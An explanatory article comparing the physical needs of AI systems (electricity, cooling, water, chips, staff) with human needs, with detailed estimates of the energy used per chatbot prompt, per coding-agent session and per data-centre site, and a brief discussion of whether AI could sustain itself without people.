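# What AI systems need to run, compared with what people need, and whether AI could sustain itself

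## What it means for an AI system to need something

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so it does nothing unless a machine runs it. The large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. These buildings draw electricity around the clock, turn almost all of it into heat, and depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. People depend on food, shelter and one another, among other things. Comparing what AI systems and people need requires first deciding what counts as a need for each.

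A machine needs something if it would stop working without it. A data centre needs cooling in this sense, just as a car engine needs oil. This kind of need doesn't imply wanting. Whether any AI system has wants or feelings is a separate question, and the answer doesn't change how much electricity the system needs.

### From the screen to the chip

Suppose someone types a seventy-five-word question into a chatbot on a phone. The phone does very little of the work. It sends the text over the internet to the edge of the company's own network. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next for Google's Gemini assistant. The network inside the data centre passes the text to an "AI computer", made up of one or more trays of accelerators wired to a host tray with an ordinary processor and memory. An accelerator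 is a chip built for AI computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google also has its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

Software then cuts the text into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average at about three-quarters of an English word, so the seventy-five-word question is roughly 100 tokens.

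The tokens go into the model, a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, the developer feeds the model enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The first stage of training uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a file that anyone who has it can copy, or store on a disk with the power off, without changing the weights. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and this is what the person with the phone has just started.

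*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, IBM, 2026) describes two phases in how a server answers a request. If the request has 100 input tokens, the accelerator first processes all of them in a single pass through the model and caches the intermediate results. It then produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model and another reading of the whole cache, which grows with the answer, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes.

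For each pass the accelerator has to load the weights from its memory, layer by layer, and it loads them once whether the pass serves one person or fifty. So servers handle many people's requests together. Ramani and Tantawi write the time for one pass as

T(X) = α + Xδ

where X is the number of requests in progress, α is the fixed time per pass (loading the weights is part of it) and δ is the average time that each request adds. If X doubles, T less than doubles. This is good for efficiency and awkward for accounting, because no request has a machine to itself. "The energy used by one question" is always a share of something larger, and somebody has to choose how to divide up the fixed part. Elsworth and colleagues also count machines that sit idle in reserve for a surge in traffic or a breakdown elsewhere. Those machines serve no particular question, yet the service would be slower and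 less reliable without them.

The length of a model's visible answer is a poor guide to how much computation produced it. Many current models produce "reasoning" tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills these as output although they don't appear in the answer. AI agents can need even more computation. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web, writing files and running programs, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as doing this "with little to no human oversight". Ordinary software calls the model, carries out the action specified in the output, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, so one instruction from a user can lead to a great many calls. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates in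 *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query. An energy figure "per query" is therefore of little use unless the kind of query is known.

### What the building supplies

The data centre keeps the accelerator in working order. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) breaks down where the electricity goes. In a modern data centre, servers use about 60% on average, storage around 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines up to another 5%. Cooling uses from about 7% at an efficient large site to over 30% at a less efficient company-owned one. Batteries and backup generators for power cuts rarely run, but the operator still has to buy and maintain them.

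AI puts unusual strain on this equipment. According to the IEA, a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could by 2027 have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households, and the site must remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce. The load can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are installing large batteries.

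Data centres also need staff, though few for their size. Data centre companies told JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, that a typical site of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them on contract. Fortune (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs for a typical data centre. These numbers cover people at or near the site, but not those who run the power station, make the chips or deliver replacement pumps. Construction alone can occupy thousands of people for months.

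### Watts, watt-hours and PUE

People often confuse watts with watt-hours. A watt (W) is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy, while a watt-hour (Wh) is an amount of energy. Power relates to energy as speed relates to distance. A device that draws 100 W uses 1,000 Wh, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh), in ten hours. An adult's body also uses food energy at a rate of about 100 W.

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA puts the electricity consumption of all the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, at 485 TWh in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 55 GW. Operators pay for the energy they use, but the grid also has to deliver enough power at every moment. A site that cannot get its power on a hot afternoon gains nothing from a surplus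 the following night.

Some of the electricity entering a data centre never reaches a computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, another 0.2 kWh goes to cooling, fans, pumps and losses in the wiring. The lowest possible value is 1.0. An industry group, The Green Grid, devised the measure. The International Organization for Standardization now maintains it as a formal standard (second edition, ISO 2026), which specifies how to measure PUE but sets no target.

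*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ratio of total electricity to computing electricity of 1.52 among operators who answered the Uptime Institute's yearly questionnaire. New sites routinely achieve 1.3 or lower, and Elsworth and colleagues use about 1.1 for Google's data centers. At 1.52, about a third of the electricity goes to something other than computing, compared with about an eleventh at 1.1.

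It is easy to read too much into PUE, because it measures the building's efficiency and ignores what the computers achieve. A hall full of servers doing pointless work can score very well. PUE also leaves out water. Some sites cool their machines by evaporation, and *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a study that Amazon Web Services funded, notes that using water on site can often lower PUE. An operator may therefore look better on electricity partly because its site uses water.

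### Keeping going, replacing, multiplying

The needs described so far are those of a single afternoon, and the list grows over longer periods. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, imagines AI systems left with no people to look after them. She argues that just to avoid powering down, they would have to "continuously battle entropy like our own bodies do" by maintaining, repairing and eventually replacing the equipment they run on. To grow in number, they would need to do much more. She treats running the equipment and replacing it as one job, but it helps to separate them because they require different resources and fail at very different speeds.

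| Level of need | What an AI system requires | What a person requires |
|---|---|---|
| To keep running | Electricity at every moment, cooling (often with water), a network connection, staff on watch | Air, water, food, sleep, warmth |
| To replace what wears out | New chips, drives, pumps and batteries; technicians to fit them; factories to make them | Food again, as material for new tissue; medical care; repairs to clothes and home |
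| To multiply | More accelerators, buildings and power stations, and the mines and factories behind them | Pregnancy and birth, then many years of feeding, care and teaching |

An accelerator stops at once if its electricity is cut and no batteries take over, but a cut in the supply of new chips might go unnoticed for years. Donnellan and colleagues report that some operators now aim to replace their computing hardware in under four years. That is partly a choice, since newer machines do more work for the same power and an old one may run well past the replacement date. A data centre can also keep running on spare parts for a while, so it can appear to be in better condition than it is.

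Bodies and machines differ most in how their parts are replaced. Given food, a body makes most of its own replacement parts, renewing skin, blood and bone without anyone directing the work. When a part fails in a server, the replacement has to come from a factory. A GPU costs between $25,000 and $40,000, according to Fortune.

A person who goes without air for long enough dies, and restoring the air does not help, but a model that loses power can be restarted. Its weights are still on the disk, and they can run again next week or in ten years, provided that a working copy and a suitable computer still exist. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) notes that models "don't wear out after they are trained". The equipment that stores and runs them does wear out. An AI system therefore needs electricity to operate, but it can continue to exist without power as long as a copy of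 its weights survives.

Multiplying also takes two steps for an AI system. Copying the weights takes very few resources, but a copy needs an accelerator to do any work. Cotra suggests that AI systems might at first fit more copies onto the same hardware, by making their code more efficient or by training smaller models to replace larger ones. Once those savings ran out, running more copies would require mining more quartz and making more silicon wafers, chips, buildings and power stations. Human populations have no equivalent to copying weights, since every additional person has to grow up.

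### Where to draw the line

How much energy a person uses depends on what is counted. The narrowest count includes only the brain, which does the thinking. A wider one includes the whole body, since a brain soon dies without a heart and lungs. A still wider one adds the household's lights, cooker and refrigerator. The average household in the United States uses 10,500 kWh of electricity a year by Epoch AI's figures, an average of about 1,200 W shared among everyone who lives there. The widest count divides all the energy a country uses by its population, which takes in the roads, hospitals, farms and steelworks that households rely on. All of these counts are valid, but the widest gives a far larger figure than the narrowest.

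A measurement's system boundary is the stated list of what it counts and what it leaves out. A machine's power use can be measured within nested boundaries. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has a power rating of 700 W. According to Epoch AI, a server containing eight of them can draw 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, and the data centre's overhead brings the total to up to about 1,500 W per chip. Widening the boundary therefore roughly doubles the figure for the same chip. Elsworth and colleagues count the accelerators, the host machine, the idle reserve and the site's overhead, but not the user's phone, the outside network or the training of the model. They also cite two published measurements of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, that differ by a factor of six because of differences in what was counted and assumed.

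A comparison of what people and AI systems need is misleading if it counts more on one side than the other. A data centre looks absurdly wasteful next to a brain alone, and so does a writer if their heating, commute and lunch are counted against a single chatbot answer. The boundary, meaning the choice of what to count, determines both results, so we learn little from them about people or machines. No boundary suits every purpose, but a fair comparison has to state which one it uses and draw it in about the same place on both sides.

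How the needs of AI systems compare with those of people can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. But to ask whether an AI system could meet its own needs, with nobody left to run the power station or make the chips, we have to include everything it cannot do without, down to the quartz mine. People who have thought hard about this second question disagree widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, holds that AI systems able to sustain themselves are nearly imminent. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, believes they might never arrive.

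## Measuring the electricity an AI uses at work

An AI system can't run for even a second without electricity, which is also the easiest of its needs to quantify. But almost nobody outside the companies that run the large models can measure it directly, because a server's meter records many people's requests together and the companies seldom publish the readings. Users get a count of their tokens because they pay by the token, and most outside estimates of electricity use start from that count.

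### From tokens to watt-hours

A log of model calls usually separates fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text the server has not processed before, such as a new question or a file that an agent has opened. Cached input is text whose intermediate results the server saved from an earlier call. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning tokens.

These tokens differ greatly in how much energy they use, and *The Cost of Context* (2026) traces the difference to the two phases of answering a request. The server reads the fresh input in one pass, which draws a lot of power, but only briefly. Writing the output draws less power but takes far more steps, so an output token generally uses much more energy than an input token. A cached token uses the least, because the server fetches a stored result instead of recomputing it.

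If n is the number of tokens of each kind and e is the energy the accelerator uses per token, the electricity for a job is

E = PUE × s × (n_fresh · e_fresh + n_cached · e_cached + n_output · e_output)

The factor s adds the rest of the server and any idle machines in reserve, and PUE adds the building.

The agent's software records the token counts at every call, so they are real measurements. Large operators publish their PUE. Elsworth and colleagues at Google provide a good measurement for s. They found that a typical prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.14 Wh in the accelerators and 0.24 Wh in total, so s and PUE together multiply the accelerators' energy by about 1.7.

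The energies per token are much less certain. For the big commercial models, outsiders have to infer all three from prices, guesses about the model's size, or measurements of smaller models that anyone can download. Some published values already include server and building overhead, so applying s and PUE to them would count that overhead twice.

### A short question

Google can measure its own machines, so it doesn't need figures for energy per token. Elsworth and colleagues added up the electricity used by every machine assigned to the Gemini app, including those running the smaller models that rank and classify text, and divided by the number of prompts. Their figure for the median text prompt in May 2025 was 0.24 Wh. The accelerators used 58% of it, the host processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10% and building overhead 8%. Counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth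 of data centres gave 0.10 Wh.

The "median" here is one model's average rather than a measurement of a single prompt. The researchers calculated the average electricity use per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method so that a small set of very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, would not distort the result. The figure is a fair description of an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts won't give Google's total, which includes energy-intensive prompts that the median does not reflect.

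Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. As Elsworth and colleagues point out, he gave no method and didn't say what the figure includes, so it is hard to use.

A few months earlier, Epoch AI had calculated a figure of 0.3 Wh per answer. It assumed a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and guessed that the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. At two arithmetic operations per weight, the answer takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 accelerator could do that in about a tenth of a second at full speed, but Epoch AI assumed it runs at 10% of full speed and so takes about one second. It also assumed that each chip draws 70% of a maximum of 1,500 W, including power for the server and building, which comes to 1,050 joules in one second. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the answer takes about 0.3 Wh. Each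 assumption could be wrong, and Epoch AI says that other reasonable choices give results from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

The most careful outside estimate comes from Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a study by Microsoft employees that the journal *Joule* published in 2026. They calculated the energy per token by dividing a busy server's power by the number of tokens it generates per second. For example, a server with eight H100s that draws 7.1 kW and generates 2,300 tokens a second uses about 3.1 joules per token. With a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer then uses 0.31 Wh. The figure of 2,300 is an illustration, chosen because it reproduces their result.

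Oviedo and colleagues estimated the electricity used per answer by drawing 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE for each model. For three models with more than 200 billion weights, and answers with a median length of 300 tokens, the median estimate was 0.31 Wh, and half of the estimates lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. With a median of 5,000 output tokens, as when a model reasons at length before it answers, the median estimate rose to 3.91 Wh, with half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

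The four short-prompt figures don't measure quite the same thing, so they agree less strongly than they appear to. Google's 0.24 Wh includes idle machines, but the 0.31 Wh figure does not. When Oviedo and colleagues scale up to a whole fleet, they add 31% for idle capacity, networking and uneven demand, which would raise 0.31 Wh to about 0.41 Wh. It still seems safe to say that a short text answer from a large model in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour.

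Long answers are less certain. Because each new token takes another reading of the growing cache, the reads pile up. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives the number of cache reads for an answer as

T_out · T_in + T_out(T_out − 1)/2

where T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens. With 100 input tokens, an answer of 300 tokens needs about 75,000 reads and an answer of 5,000 tokens about 13 million. The answer is 17 times longer and needs about 170 times as many reads. Other parts of the work grow only in line with length, so the total energy rises much less steeply than that, but the energy per output token isn't constant. Oviedo and colleagues had speed measurements only up to 4,000 output tokens and assumed no further slowing beyond that, which they say probably makes their figure for long answers too low. In the *Joule* abstract, Oviedo and colleagues also note that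 fewer long requests can share a server.

A small share of long answers can account for most of the electricity used. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion short queries a day would take about 0.7 GWh, and that the total rises to 1.7 GWh if one query in ten is long. The median energy per query would hardly change.

### What an agent uses

The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much work an agent does. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, Hausfather (2026) analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Between 31 May and 25 July 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls (about twelve per prompt) that processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that they used about 170 kWh of electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times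 what the median Gemini prompt uses.

Very little of this was text for him to read, since output made up only about 0.4% of the tokens. About 96% were cached input, because the agent sends its whole context back to the model at every step. This seems to be normal for agents. *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (2026), a computational chemistry paper, reports cached input shares of 97.4% for an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 and 98.3% for one running GPT-6 Astra.

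Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, had done a similar calculation in January with his own Claude Code logs and got 41 Wh for his median session, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. The difference is mainly due to session size. Couch's median session involved 24 model calls and 592,439 tokens, while Hausfather's involved over a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, partly because he was running large data analyses with several agents at once. Both used roughly 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens.

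Couch's electricity use is also closer to Hausfather's when measured by day rather than by session. Couch estimates that he uses 1,300 Wh on a median day, when he typically has two or three agents running for hours, while Hausfather averages 3,000 Wh a day. Couch's median day uses more than thirty times as much electricity as his median session, so a few long sessions probably account for most of his use.

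Couch's energies per token show how much guesswork sits under such figures. He started from Epoch AI's estimate that a ChatGPT query with 100,000 input tokens takes about 40 Wh. Anthropic charged five times as much for an output token as for a fresh input token, and he assumed that the energy follows the same ratio. With about 530 output tokens, that gives

40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens

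and therefore 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Cached input cost a tenth of fresh input, so he put it at 39 Wh per million. At these rates, one step of an agent that rereads 100,000 cached tokens, takes in 2,000 new ones and writes 300 uses 3.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 5.3 Wh, which is over twenty short chatbot prompts.

Couch calls this napkin math and says he chose the 100,000-token case to be pessimistic. The same method applied to Epoch AI's short query gives 110 Wh per million input tokens, less than a third of his figure. As a rough check, he worked out that his use came to about 75 Wh for every dollar of Anthropic's list prices. At that rate, the company's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, would correspond to around 85 MW for running its models. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, had separately put the figure above 80 MW. Both figures rely on guesses, but comparing them would probably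 have revealed a tenfold error.

Hausfather applied three sets of published factors to his token counts: Couch's, those of a tool called claude-carbon, and those of the carbon-accounting firm Watershed. According to Trellis, Watershed proposed in July 2026 that companies report their AI emissions per million tokens, along with the electricity used. Hausfather calls the three methods independent, which seems to overstate their differences. Couch and claude-carbon both infer energy from prices, and Hausfather's central estimate with Watershed's factors also assumes that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a tenth is right.

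### The average power of one user's agents

Dividing the energy by the time turns it into a power, which is easier to compare with other things. Eight weeks are 1,344 hours, so

170,000 Wh ÷ 1,344 h ≈ 126 W

with a range of 52 to 246 W. Averaged over day and night, Hausfather's agents drew about as much as an old-fashioned bright light bulb, or slightly more than the 100 W or so at which an adult's body uses food energy.

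Power use was far from steady. On his heaviest day, several agents worked in parallel on a large geospatial analysis and used about 11 kWh, an average of about 460 W over 24 hours. Dividing the 170 kWh by the hours in eight forty-hour working weeks, instead of by every hour, gives about 530 W. Anyone comparing this use with a person's therefore has to specify which hours they count.

The 126 W covers the data centre's electricity for one person's requests. It leaves out his laptop, which draws about 50 W, and the energy used to train the model and make the chips. It depends on how much work he gave the agents, and he says he probably uses far more than the typical user. Someone who asks a chatbot ten short questions a day uses 2.4 Wh by Google's figure, an average of 0.1 W.

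### Where estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to count prompts. If Hausfather had multiplied his 1,138 prompts by the published figures for a chatbot, he would have got about 0.3 kWh instead of 170. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, suggests measuring the energy per completed task, which includes the energy used by failed attempts. Failures can make a large difference. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), doubling an agent's output token limit on a construction task cut the energy per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen, because many more runs succeeded. Energy per task is hard to predict, though. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a small share of coding tasks uses very large numbers of tokens, and that models' predictions of their own token use are consistently too low.

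Adding up token counts from logs can also give too high a total. Claude Code may write several lines for a single model response and repeat the full token count on each, so adding up the lines overstates the total by a factor of about 2.2. Hausfather and Couch both removed the repeats. Hausfather also used Claude to help with the analysis, but the log files were stored twice and the program Claude wrote added up both copies. He noticed only because the total looked too high.

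The biggest uncertainty is how much energy a cached token uses. Counting cached tokens as fresh ones would make the energy estimate about seventeen times too high for the agents in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, but the right ratio for commercial models is unknown. When Hausfather varies the energy of a cached token from 1% to 25% of that of a fresh one, his estimate for an average day rises from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, which accounts for nearly his whole range.

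In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that smaller models use. They ran coding agents on 500 real software bugs, read the GPU's built-in energy counter at every model call, and fitted an energy per token for each kind of token. The table converts some of their results to watt-hours per million tokens and lists them beside Couch's.

| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | What it includes |
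|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, for Claude Opus 4.5 (inferred) | 390 | 39 | 1,950 | Server and building |
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B on an Nvidia B200 (measured) | 9.4 | 0.57 | 980 | GPU only, without its idle power |
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an Nvidia B200 (measured) | 1.8 | 0.15 | 180 | GPU only, without its idle power |

In these measurements, a cached token takes about 6% to 8% of the energy of a fresh one, close to the 10% that Couch and Hausfather assume. But an output token takes about 100 times as much energy as a fresh input token, where Couch assumed five times. If an agent uses a mix of tokens like Hausfather's, Couch's figures imply that over 60% of its energy goes on rereading cached text and about 13% on output. The measured figures for the 27-billion-weight model imply about 11% for rereading and 81% for output.

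It isn't clear which ratio is closer for a large commercial model. The GPU's counter cannot separate one request from another, so the method suits a chip that handles one request at a time. On a busy commercial server, many requests share each loading of the weights, which should greatly reduce the energy used for output but save less on input. The true ratio there is probably between 5 and 100.

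The measurements show that a system can process fewer tokens and still use more electricity. With the 27-billion-weight model, a single agent processed 2.7 million tokens and used 16 Wh per bug. A team of agents called HyperAgent processed only 1.6 million tokens but used 34 Wh, because it wrote more than twice as much output. Cho and colleagues also shortened the context by keeping only the five most recent tool results. This increased energy use in every case, because the agents had to search again for the information they had lost.

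The share of energy that caching saves may vary even for one model. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared cached and uncached calls at lengths up to 32,672 tokens. The energy of an uncached call grew faster than its length, while that of a cached call grew roughly in proportion, so caching saved a larger share at longer contexts. Agents often work with contexts much longer than those tested.

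Estimates also go out of date. For years the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries. Epoch AI's estimate is 0.3 Wh. It attributes most of the tenfold difference to the earlier estimate's assumption of 2,000 output tokens and 4,000 input tokens per query, and the rest to an older chip running at full power and a somewhat larger model. Tests that send a server one request at a time also overstate the energy a commercial service uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that unrealistic conditions like these inflate results by a factor of 4 to 20. But a high figure may have been right when it was made. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through changes to the models, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier.

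The underlying problem is that companies don't disclose enough about their models. Epoch AI had to guess the size of GPT-4o. Couch then applied a figure for GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, a different company's model. Even if a model's size were known, its energy use could vary widely. *Position* (2026), which calls for developers to report joules per token, collects measurements for models of about 65 billion weights and finds around 3.5 joules per token with weights stored at 16 bits each, but 1.2 joules at 4 bits. Users usually can't tell which version they are getting.

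The companies' own figures still describe chatbots rather than agents. Google's 0.24 Wh and Altman's 0.34 Wh both date from 2025 and are for chatbot prompts. The French company Mistral published carbon emissions and water use for a chatbot answer that year. Anthropic had published no energy figure per prompt or per token when Hausfather wrote in August 2026. *WFDB-x* (2026), a later software project whose agents read 4.73 billion input tokens with Claude Opus 5.5, found no such figure either and used Couch's numbers from January. By then Anthropic charged a hundredth as much for a cached token as for an output token, down from a fiftieth for Opus 4.5. Because Couch's method uses prices, repeating it with the new ones would have halved the estimated energy of a cached token relative to an output token, with no new measurement.

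## Adding up what a data centre needs

Hausfather's agents averaged 126 W, but data centre equipment comes in larger units. Each unit needs power, cooling and eventual replacement even if few people are using it.

### From one chip to a whole site

Most of the estimates so far assume Nvidia's H100, which is now two generations old. The current chip, the Rubin, reportedly has a power rating more than three times as high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* says Nvidia raised the rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. A server with eight Rubins draws about 24 kW, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi. A rack of 72 draws roughly 190 or 230 kW, depending on the power setting, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the manufacturer Supermicro, plans sites in blocks of 1,152 chips,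 or sixteen racks, and allows 5 MW for each block.

| Equipment | Power | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin chip | 2.3 kW | 2.3 kW |
| Server with 8 chips | about 24 kW | 3.0 kW |
| Rack with 72 chips | 190–230 kW | 2.6–3.2 kW |
| Block of 16 racks | 5 MW | 4.3 kW |

Supermicro assumes 227 kW per rack, so sixteen racks account for 3.6 MW of the 5 MW. The rest presumably goes to storage, networking and cooling.

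Nvidia's own plan is tighter, with 40,000 Rubins on a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. But the racks to hold them would draw about 106 MW even at the lower setting, so the plan can only work if the chips rarely all peak together or if software limits their power.

Machines usually run below their rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined power readings from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from larger training runs. Even heavy training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the server's 10.2 kW rating, or about 7.8 kW. Estimates based on the rating were off by 27% to 37%.

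Racks have become much denser. According to the IEA (2026), one of Nvidia's racks in 2020 held 32 chips and drew about 13 kW, and the generation before Rubin reached 130 kW. A forthcoming rack the size of a refrigerator will draw 600 kW, equal to the peak demand of 65 households. The IEA calls this rack Rubin, but Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* identifies it as Rubin Ultra, a later version due in 2027.

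The largest sites have thousands of racks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest as of November 2026, with a power capacity of about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is second at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

These figures cover only the computing equipment. To estimate the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies them by a peak PUE, by default about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. This gives 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and 1,320 MW for Colossus 2, which reverses their order. The order means little, though, because only about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2's computing equipment, that range is 680 to 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*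 (2026) still ranked Colossus 2 first in November by computing capacity, which is not the same as power. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why peak power matters

A site's yearly energy use is its capacity multiplied by the hours in a year and by the average share of that capacity in use. The IEA cites a study by the Electric Power Research Institute that found an average share of 75% at the very large sites it examined and 57% at smaller ones that rent out space. A site with a 1 GW connection would use about 6.6 TWh a year at 75% and 5.0 TWh at 57%. Either way, the wires, transformers and power stations must be able to deliver the full gigawatt.

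World averages understate how much of the local electricity supply data centres use in some places. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but the IEA reports shares of 20% to 30% in some of the places where they cluster. Yearly totals for renewable contracts can also mislead. Data centre companies have contracted for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what the sector uses, but a solar farm that produces enough over a year produces nothing at night. The grid then supplies the site from whatever is running, often gas or coal.

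Operators typically aim to have power 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time, which allows between five minutes and half a minute of outages each year. Grids in rich countries fail for a few minutes to ten hours a year. When the grid fails, batteries supply power first, and backup generators take over if the outage lasts.

Batteries also absorb the sudden swings in an AI site's load, which occur because thousands of chips compute together, then pause together to exchange data. The IEA describes one group of training machines whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical gas turbine derived from a jet engine can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 50 MW turbine would need about a minute to match that increase. Capacitors handle the fastest swings and batteries the slower ones. Software can also steady the load by running pointless calculations on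 the chips during the pauses, but this wastes electricity.

Some developers want to generate all their own power with gas turbines. Breakdowns and maintenance leave a turbine available only 85% to 95% of the time, so a site needs spares. Suppose a site needs 1 GW and buys 100 MW turbines that are each available 95% of the time, independently of one another. With ten turbines, all of them would be available only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With thirteen, the site would still run short for about 27 hours a year. Sixteen would cut the shortfall to about three minutes a year, or 99.999% availability. The IEA similarly calculates that 1 GW of demand needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more.

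The sixteen turbines do not fail independently if they all take gas from one pipeline. A fault in the pipeline would stop them all, so the site would also need a second fuel or diesel generators. The spare turbines also make the electricity expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, the IEA puts the cost in the United States at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in states such as Texas. A large site in Tennessee started on more than 400 MW of its own turbines, then cut back on them once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries.

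### Getting rid of the heat

Fans can't move enough air through a 230 kW rack to cool it. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, picks up their heat and carries it out of the building. There are two main ways to release that heat outside.

A cooling tower removes heat by letting some of its water evaporate. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would use about 1.5 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it drew. At that rate, a site drawing a steady 100 MW would use about 3.6 million litres a day.

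A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Liquid stays in the pipes while fans blow outside air across them, so the site uses very little water after the first filling, but the fans use electricity and cool less well on hot days. Colossus 2 uses dry coolers. Epoch AI (2026) expects the finished site to have about 1,390 MW of dry cooling capacity for 1,531 MW of computing equipment, with mobile coolers providing the rest.

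The phrase "closed loop" can therefore be misleading. Almost every liquid-cooled site has a closed loop running past the chips, but if that loop passes its heat to a cooling tower, the site still evaporates water.

Newer chips make dry cooling easier because they tolerate warmer liquid. Nvidia specifies 45°C for the liquid entering a Rubin rack. Outside air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so a radiator can cool the liquid without a chiller, which is essentially a large refrigerator. Hashrate Index says this works in most climates.

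### Water at the site and water at the power station

A data centre with dry coolers may still depend on a lot of water, because many power stations evaporate water to cool their steam. A steam plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 1.5 kWh of heat for every kilowatt-hour it generates. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would take 2.2 litres of water, though some of the heat usually goes up the chimney instead. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water while they run.

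The water behind one kilowatt-hour of computing is

W = w_site + PUE × w_power

where w_site is the water the site evaporates for each kilowatt-hour of computing and w_power is the water the power station uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A site that evaporates 1.5 litres and runs on wind uses about 1.5 litres in all. A site with dry coolers, a PUE of 1.2 and electricity from a steam plant that uses 2 litres per kilowatt-hour uses 2.4 litres, none of it on the premises. For the town next door, the first site matters more. A full account of what the AI needs has to include both.

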